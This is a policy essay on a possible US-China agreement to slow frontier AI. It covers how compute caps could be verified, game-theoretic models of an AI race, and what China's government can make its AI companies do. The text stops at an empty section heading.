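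Each method gives inspectors a chance to steal secrets. A rival would most like to have a saved copy of a model, and could use a map of a country's data centres in a war. Engineers therefore want sealed devices that report only whether a rule has been broken. Both countries would have to trust these devices, so they might have to build them together or take apart randomly chosen ones. Amodei's evaluators could avoid some of these problems because they would work inside the companies and could talk to staff. But China would be unlikely to trust American evaluators chosen by American companies, and it would be just as reluctant to admit foreign evaluators to its own companies.

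The devices are not ready. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on them as a small group. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, concludes from the research that today a treaty to stop training would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

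A severe limit may be easier to check than a mild one. It is easy to see that a data centre has no power, but showing that a busy one is doing only what the treaty allows takes sophisticated equipment. A total shutdown would also do both countries far more harm, since hospitals and factories that rely on AI would lose it too. Governments that want a less damaging slowdown will have to fund research on inspections well before they need them, as the *Pacing the Frontier* statement recommends.

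Chinese and Western researchers are already doing some of this research together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, look at past cooperation for lessons on what the two countries could and could not check together.

### An example with a gigawatt cap

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's. Suppose that America has 18 gigawatts of AI data centres and China has 2, with equally good chips, and that a treaty lets each country add 2 gigawatts a year. After three years America would have 24 gigawatts and China 8, so America's advantage would have shrunk from 9:1 to 3:1. If the treaty instead let each country grow by 10% a year, America would again have about 24 gigawatts, but China would have only 2.7, and the ratio would still be 9:1. Both versions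 slow America about equally, but only the one that lets each country add the same number of gigawatts gives China a good reason to sign.

China might not be able to use its larger allowance. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 2 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million of them. Together they would have twice the computing power of all the main AI chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, and China would need the same amount again every year. With American export controls still in place, China would remain well below a nominally equal cap for some time.

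If China cheated by hiding 100,000 chips as good as the H100, they would need about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. That would be hard to miss in one building, but easy to overlook if it were spread over ten sites in a country with 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds. Getting the sites to work together on one model would be difficult but possible. In 90 days they could then carry out about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, assuming that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That is thirty times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 could do in the same time. The secret project would therefore probably not overtake an American company that was racing openly, though it would be much more dangerous if the American companies had stopped.

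Better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap even if nobody cheated. Suppose they triple what each chip can achieve every year, and that without a treaty America would double its data centres every year. After three years without the treaty, its companies would have 216 times as much effective computing power as at the start, with new data centres multiplying it by 8 and better algorithms by 27. With the cap they would have 36 times as much, and would reach 216 times after about four and a half years, a delay of about a year and a half.

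The delay could be longer, because companies find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. It could be shorter if companies replaced old chips with more efficient ones, because they could then do more calculations within the same limit on electricity. Negotiators could deal with new chips by limiting computing power instead of electricity, and with better algorithms by lowering the cap every few years. But Rendall and colleagues expect developers to eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no cap on large data centres would prevent. People would still need to learn how to control such an AI, and a cap can give them more time to do so.

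### Whether central control helps

China's system would make it easier for the government to comply with an agreement, as well as to order a halt. The state-owned electricity companies could report how much power every data centre used, and no court would keep inspectors out. In the United States, Congress might refuse to let Chinese officials into private buildings.

The same system would make cheating easier. Journalists, local opponents or its own staff might expose a secret American data centre. More than a thousand employees of American laboratories signed a public warning about their own industry, and some of them would probably report a broken treaty too. A Chinese engineer at a military laboratory would have far more to fear from speaking out and fewer people to tell. The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned it. Democracies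 keep military secrets as well, so Beijing would also have reason to worry about American cheating.

Parrack considers the related danger that China might combine the chips of all its companies in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. An agreement could address this by limiting each country's total computing power rather than each company's, though China could still use its share more effectively.

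Negotiators can reduce the problem by relying on physical evidence that doesn't depend on the political system, such as how much electricity chips use and satellite images of cooling units. The more an agreement depends on whistleblowers, honest records or a free press, the more it favours the country that can silence people. Central control therefore makes a Chinese promise easier to keep but harder to believe, so inspections must meet a higher standard.

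### Who would keep the lead

A slowdown tends to keep countries in the order in which they started. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to pressure Beijing into a deal that binds both sides.

Amodei's plan has this problem because he promises that America would keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and he would still refuse to sell China chips. To Beijing, this looks like a request to stop catching up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his reply to those who fear that China would win as saying that America has other ways to slow China down and a big enough advantage to allow some caution. That may reassure Congress, but it gives China no reason to sign an agreement.

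If export controls keep China from getting enough chips, America can slow down for longer before China catches up, even without an agreement. Washington may also be able to offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. But it can't use the controls both to keep its lead and to get an agreement, and a government that refuses to give up any of its advantage is asking for a slower race that it still wins.

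China would gain from an agreement to slow down even while it trails the United States, because the agreement would bind the American companies that are most likely to build an uncontrollable AI first. Beijing's domestic controls can't do that. How much China's leaders value this depends on whether they take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. If they do, they may accept a cap that lets China catch up slowly, but if they see AI as just a useful technology like electricity, they will suspect that almost any limit is a trick to hold China back.

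### The companies' own interests

Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, whom Forlini interviewed, calls Amodei's essay "an attempt to hang on to a vanishing market lead". A slowdown could suit Anthropic, because rules written around the leading companies' methods may be expensive for smaller rivals to follow, and a leader that slows down along with everyone else keeps its lead. Both governments dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September, so for now Anthropic can make its proposal without facing the consequences of a slowdown.

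However, the proposal would limit Anthropic too. The waiting period would keep the company from using its best new model in its own research, where a leading laboratory has the most to gain. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement also brought together employees of companies that compete fiercely and would not all benefit from the same rules. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, says the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't.

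Companies have given up little through their voluntary measures so far. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. A company's motives matter less if outsiders can measure what it gives up, but they are still a good reason not to let companies write the limits or choose the inspectors.

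### Other countries and published models

Even a perfect agreement between the United States and China would not bind other countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects aiming at general AI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed the dangers. When many groups can each decide alone whether to go ahead, the least cautious one may make that choice for everyone.

Few of these projects could continue at the frontier if the United States and China opposed them, because they would need scarce chips. The two countries could require every large chip buyer to accept inspections. They would have to count chips by owner as well as by location, since Chinese companies already rent many computers abroad. Otherwise a company could obey the cap at home and train its next model in Malaysia. The countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands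 and Japan, would have to join early.

Open-weight models are harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and change the model. No treaty can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. Users can also improve it with far fewer chips than it took to train, on computers too small for inspectors to notice. Even a slowdown that began today would leave very capable models in circulation.

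A treaty could still stop companies from publishing stronger models than those already available. Without such a ban, any country outside the agreement could start from the latest published model and would need much less computing power to surpass it. China would give up more than America under a ban, because its companies use free models to win customers around the world.

If the two governments can't agree on any limit, they could still share what they learn about controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues think this might succeed even if everything else fails, because neither country benefits when the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research requires no inspectors, and each country can do it without waiting for the other. But a method that makes an AI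 obey its makers also makes it more useful to them, so each government might hold back its most important discoveries.

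## What models of a technology race show

Several researchers have turned the arguments for and against racing into mathematical models. They give each outcome a score and work out what a government that wanted the highest score would do. These models can show which beliefs would make racing sensible, and how far those beliefs would have to change before restraint made more sense. They can't predict whether the United States and China will race, because nobody knows the true scores.

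### How the danger changes the game

Suppose America and China each choose once whether to race or hold back. In this invented scoring, each country gets 6 if both hold back. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser −8, but a catastrophe such as loss of control gives both −90. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if one country races, and *p* the chance if both do.

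A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so on average it scores 10(1 − *q*) − 90*q*, or 10 − 100*q*. Its rival scores −8(1 − *q*) − 90*q*, or −8 − 82*q*. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of 10 or −8, which is worth 1 on average. Each therefore scores (1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 1 − 91*p*. One country's average scores are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
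|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | −8 − 82*q* |
| **Race** | 10 − 100*q* | 1 − 91*p* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 10 − 100*q* is more than 6, which means *q* is below 4%.

If *q* is 2% and *p* is 5%, the scores are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 6 for each | America −9.64, China 8 |
| **America races** | America 8, China −9.64 | −3.55 for each |

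America does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 8 rather than 6 if China holds back, and −3.55 rather than −9.64 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get −3.55, although both would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep silent than if both betray.

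If *q* is 10% and *p* is 15%, the scores become:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 6 for each | America −16.2, China 0 |
| **America races** | America 0, China −16.2 | −12.65 for each |

America now does better by making the same choice as China. If China holds back, America gets 6 by holding back and 0 by racing. If China races, America gets −12.65 by racing and −16.2 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

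In this model, America does better by holding back than by racing if the chance that China holds back is above 37%. If *r* is that chance, America's expected score is 6*r* − 16.2(1 − *r*) for holding back and −12.65(1 − *r*) for racing.

Suppose *q* stays at 10% but a race between two countries is much more dangerous, with *p* at 25%. If the rival races, racing too now scores −21.75, which is worse than the −16.2 from holding back. Holding back is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so a government that believed these numbers would hold back even if its rival raced.

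A fourth result is possible if racing alone is fairly safe but racing together is not. With *q* at 2% and *p* at 15%, each country wants to race if the other holds back (8 against 6) and to hold back if the other races (−9.64 against −12.65). This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each country would try to convince the other that nothing could make it stop.

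### How bad it is to lose

The loser's score of −8 doesn't affect the 4% threshold, because a country that races against a restrained rival isn't going to lose. The threshold would therefore be the same however terrible it was to lose to China, a danger that people who want to race often stress. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes this point with a similar model, in which joint restraint scores zero. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone is worse than joint restraint once the risk of catastrophe passes 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

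Fear of losing also raises the amount of trust a country needs before it holds back. If losing scored −40 instead of −8, the second table would still describe a stag hunt, but America would have to be 76% sure that China would hold back, rather than 37%. If losing scored 3, because the loser could copy the winner's AI within months, America would do better to hold back even if China raced.

The threshold depends on how leaders weigh victory against catastrophe. An official who scored catastrophe at −20 instead of −90 would race alone at any risk below 13%. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about officials like this, who would accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind. A smaller prize lowers the threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that general AI would bring a decisive advantage, so in a later version of their table they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same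 as for joint restraint, and racing is no longer the better choice against a rival that holds back.

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave out the risk of catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety always loses security by this measure, because the formula has no term for catastrophe. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. Some officials may think this way, but people who want a joint slowdown dispute that assumption.

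### How careful a leader can afford to be

Real developers can also race with more or less care. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins with a working AI. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

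Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the team behind can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. It then gets slightly less than *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays only if:

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can be as safe as its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1, without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The team behind would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win, because the chance of avoiding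 disaster is then 0.5 and the leader's win is worth 0.6 to it (0.5 × 0.6).

This result supports part of the case for staying ahead, because a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But lower enmity helps just as much, and a policy that increases both the lead and enmity can make the leader less safe. If export controls increased America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

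Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and more information usually increase the danger. Suppose enmity is 1 and chance gives each team a capability anywhere between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

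Information about rivals is usually dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay in front. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

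### RAND's two countries

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models governments' choices directly. Each of two identical countries chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. They choose at the same time, with the same information and the same view of the dangers, and their companies follow the national decision. In the model, one of the two countries is certain to build general AI.

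In one model, two countries race to build general AI, and each can be careful or accelerate. The first to build it gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than a half. When both are careful, either can therefore gain an expected (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, but it also loses *c*.

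If the gain from accelerating is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is larger, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, here a stag hunt. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so joint restraint is stable if the cost is above 2. If accelerating raised the chance by only 5 percentage points, a cost above 0.4 would be enough.

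In this model, a country always does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates, however great the danger, because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The second country to accelerate therefore adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a higher *c* when both accelerate would change the game. In the invented example above, that extra danger made it sensible for a country to stop even if its rival did not.

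Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until general AI arrives, with their choices also affecting what they earn from ordinary AI along the way. For example, accelerating might bring a country a net gain of 1 if general AI arrived in that round, while a careful country would earn 0.1 more from ordinary AI in every round in which general AI didn't arrive. If the chance of arrival is 5% per round, the gain from accelerating, weighted by the odds of arrival, is 0.05/0.95 × 1, or about 0.05. This is less than 0.1, so both countries can stay careful. If the chance rises to 20%, the weighted gain is 0.25, which is more than 0.1, and restraint fails. An agreement that works while general AI seems distant may therefore fail as general AI gets closer.

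Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that both value the later rounds and can detect cheating. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AI to more countries, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

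### A leader and a laggard

In RAND's model the countries are equals, but in reality America is ahead of China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models a race in which one country can be ahead. Each country can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI safe. Pausing slows a country somewhat but doesn't take it out of the contest. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

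If the countries are level and the winner takes everything, the formulas in the paper give two thresholds. When catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. (These figures assume the lowest level of technological uncertainty that the paper plots.)

The two countries' choices can differ when one has a lead slightly larger than the speed it would lose by pausing. If catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses whatever happens, but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The country behind will join the pause only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. China is currently behind, so a pause may depend more on Beijing's fear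 of catastrophe than on Washington's.

A joint pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. If that advantage is 30% smaller, the threshold for a pause between two countries that are level in the race falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win has almost the same effect, because a country gains less by racing if speed does not guarantee victory.

### Hidden work

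All these models give less reason for hope if a country can race unnoticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. There is no danger as long as researchers know how to control the best AI. Beyond that point, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

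Suppose that racing at full speed increases a firm's profits by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%, that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, and that the risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 5% a year, the firms race. If it is above 10%, an endless race is no longer stable, but it is stable for both firms to move at the speed of safety research. Between 5% and 10%, either outcome is possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of a racing firm's speed, these thresholds would fall to 1% and 2%, because a firm would give up little by slowing to match it. Funding safety research could therefore make restraint easier as well as AI safer.

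If a firm's progress stays hidden for some time, restraint is harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger. If firms that do safety research advance at half speed, a firm that raced secretly for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. Secrecy makes no difference when the danger is very low, because the firms race anyway, or when it is very high, because neither wants to race.

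Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who can see a firm's unreleased models would help. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their paper, *Racing to the precipice*, have no agreement to keep and can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Under an agreement, each side also needs to know whether the other is keeping it. Together, the two findings support inspections that report whether a country has broken the rules but reveal as little as possible about how good its AI is.

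*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will quit first.

### Experiments with players

Real people do not always act as these formulas assume, so some researchers have had players run a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more in that round but increases the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Two companies that are always safe earn an average of 59 each, compared with 68 each if both are always unsafe and neither loses everything. Safety is therefore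 better for both when the chance of losing everything is above about 13%.

In the experiment, falling behind drove players to develop unsafely, which fits Roussel and colleagues' result that the laggard is harder to restrain. But players who developed unsafely risked only their own winnings, whereas losing control of general AI would hurt both countries. The experiment therefore can't show how players would treat a shared danger.

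*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with leading language models as players and finds that their choices are more extreme than people's. Researchers who use AI players to simulate a crisis between governments should therefore not assume that real officials would behave as the models do.

### Where state control comes in

None of the formulas includes how firmly a government controls its companies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if America held back, a Chinese government whose every order was obeyed would still score 8 by racing and 6 by holding back, so it would order its companies to race. Complete control would be enough to ensure restraint only if holding back were China's best choice whatever America did.

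Control matters most in a stag hunt, where each country must judge whether the other will hold back. That depends on whether the other government wants to and whether it can make its developers obey. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing sincerely wants restraint and a 90% chance that it could enforce it. Washington then puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 54%, well above the 37% America needs to hold back. Suppose Beijing also puts Washington's sincerity at 60%, but sees only a 50% chance that the president could get a halt past Congress, the courts and the companies. Beijing then puts the chance of American restraint at 30%, which is too low for China to hold back, so in this example weak control in America causes the race.

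But the secrecy that often comes with central control can cancel its benefit. If Washington put the chance that Beijing was sincere at 40%, the chance of Chinese restraint would fall to 36%, which is slightly too low. Inspections could raise it. Penalties for cheating would do more, because they would change the scores. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very few people have made concrete proposals for such penalties.

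In a game of chicken, state control could even help a government that wanted to race, because its threat never to stop would be easier to believe. A government can also change who is competing. If Beijing merged its leading laboratories, there would be fewer teams, which usually reduces the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if the merged laboratory cut America's lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leading American team would be half as safe.

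### Leaders, companies and finishing lines

A country's leaders can have different aims from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American party in power must win the next presidential election, so it may prefer policies that bring results within four years. A leader may also have personal reasons to race, and these matter more when power is concentrated. One reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* pointed out that fast progress could decide whether people now in power die of old age or live almost indefinitely. A leader who scored victory at 30 instead of 10 for that reason would race alone at any risk below 20%, even if the country as a whole would want to stop at 4%.

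Most of the models also assume a single finishing line. Without one, the winner has less to gain, because the loser can catch up. If the winner scores 7 instead of 10, a side gains from racing alone only if the risk is below about 1%.

The danger wouldn't end with the first general AI. Suppose the winner faced a 2% chance of catastrophe with that system and with each of the next four generations. The total risk would be 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or almost 10%. A leader who considered all five systems would see something closer to a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma suggested by the first system alone. The loser might also build its own superintelligence later, which would add to the danger.

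### When the two sides disagree about the danger

In the RAND model, both governments see the same dangers. If they see different ones, one government's optimism can be enough to make both race. Suppose Beijing believes the figures in the stag hunt above (*q* = 10%, *p* = 15%), while Washington believes those in the prisoner's dilemma (*q* = 2%, *p* = 5%). Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but it expects Washington to race. Its payoff is then −12.65 from racing and −16.2 from holding back, so it races too.

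If China put *p* at 25%, it would hold back and let America race alone. China would then expect to score −16.2, and America would expect to score 8. Because the more frightened government would hold back, each side has a reason to appear less frightened than it is.

Even an optimistic Washington would gain from a treaty, because its payoff would be 6 from joint restraint and −3.55 from a race. It would still be tempted to cheat, however. To deter cheating, the treaty would need to provide at least a 17% chance of detecting it in time for China to start racing too, or at least 44% if Washington saw no danger at all.

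The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be too optimistic about the safety of racing, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If five governments each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that racing was safe enough, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%.

Two governments can also race when both are frightened. Suppose each believes the stag hunt figures but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other does, and expects an unworried rival to race. Each then puts the chance of the other's restraint below the 37% needed to justify its own, so both race, though each would have stopped if it had expected the other to. Restraint could become possible without either changing its mind about the danger, but each would need good evidence of what the other believes.

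Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. But the polls are American, and a government can open an institute without giving up any AI capability, so we can infer little from this evidence about how much risk leaders in Washington or Beijing would accept to win.

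## What the Chinese state can make its AI companies do

The US government would want to know whether China could enforce a joint halt before agreeing to one. China's regulators can take an AI product off the market within days. They have much less experience controlling what a company trains in private, because most of China's AI rules apply only when a company offers a product to the public.

### Registration and tests before release

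A Chinese company usually has to register a chatbot twice before the public can use it. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, it files the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration's head office and the generative AI service with the provincial branch. The Interim Measures, China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require the second filing. They cover services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

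The company must also pass a security assessment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company has to show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values and respects individuals' rights. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk. Under the 2024 technical document that preceded it, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, and no more than 5% of those on a list of sensitive questions that it should answer.

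A model can therefore pass even if it answers one forbidden question in twenty. This is tolerable for censorship because, as *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) points out, a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. The same pass mark would be far too lax for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one answer might be enough.

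Registration has become routine. Regulators accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, by Singer and Sheehan's count. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 more in 2025, for a total of 748. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports another 48 for January and February 2026, and the next notice reports 72 for March and April.

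The regulator could keep new chatbots off the market by refusing every new application. China's games regulator did something similar in 2021, when it approved no new games for about eight months. The companies could still train new models during such a freeze.

Regulators punish companies that break the rules. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration said that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). It has also penalised two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated content properly (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). Most of the recent increase in enforcement concerns labelling and industry-specific rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations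 in China* (2026).

### Training and internal use

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a model far stronger than anything on the market and use it to design the next one without registering either model. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay this kind of use.

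Regulators see part of the training process. The April 2025 standard covers the collection of training data, and inspectors already ask where a company's data came from and how its algorithm works. Compliance Week argues that regulators could extend the security assessment from a model's outputs to its capabilities without a new legal theory. They would only need standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must provide.

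So far, China's strictest limits on development are voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework with "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Under the framework, a developer might have to restrict further work on a model that crossed a red line, but no regulator enforces this.

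China's AI rules are moving closer to covering development. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by their agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November officials described plans for safety standards that would apply from development onwards, and for laws on data, computing power and algorithms. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that the reports of these plans give neither a text nor a date. A law on computing power could let Beijing limit training directly, but it could just as well help companies get more computing power.

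### Party members and state shareholders

The Communist Party has members inside most large Chinese companies. Its constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law obliges businesses to accommodate its activities. These members could report a secret training run, but their pay and careers depend on the company's success, and many party branches in private firms do little more than hold meetings.

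The state also buys small stakes in companies, often called golden shares, that come with special rights. In 2021 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The subsidiary held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so the stake gave officials a say over content. A director can learn about a company's plans and object to them, but may not know what its engineers are running at a given time.

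Officials can also give orders to companies in which the state owns no stake. DeepSeek is funded entirely by its parent, a hedge fund, yet the authorities in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly screen investors before they may meet its managers. They have also told recruiters not to approach its staff. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). So the authorities at least know that some unreleased models exist, although no rule requires companies to register them.

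### Chips and electricity

Beijing has told companies not to buy chips they wanted. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had ordered leading technology companies to cancel orders for a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported a ban on foreign AI chips in data centres that receive state money. Centres of this kind that were less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

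These orders are easy to enforce because imported chips pass through customs and state-funded builders need the state's money. But smuggled chips avoid customs, and private companies can keep using chips they already have. In ChinaTalk's 2025 debate, the Skeptic estimated that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small, often underused clusters. These would be much harder for an inspector to monitor than a few giant sites.

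The state has more complete control over electricity, because state-owned grid companies supply nearly all data centres. Officials could cut off a site's power, as they did with many cryptocurrency miners in 2021, but any banks and hospitals that the site serves would then lose its computing services too. So far officials have mostly used electricity to help AI companies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

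### Keeping people and technology in China

Some of DeepSeek's employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. This measure, like the instruction to leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, is meant to protect Chinese technology, but it would also help enforce a halt.

China also claims some authority over AI companies that have moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the country's export and investment rules.

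In October 2026 the government proposed much broader controls. Its draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of banned or restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that restrictions could apply to models with at least two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

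Officials could use the same threshold to limit training at home, but companies could get round it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with two trillion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One with half as many parameters that learns from twice as much text needs the same, and could be as capable while staying below the threshold. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, which makes the total an even worse guide.)

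The draft would also let companies keep doing plenty of business. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps, and technology a company has already published would be exempt.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

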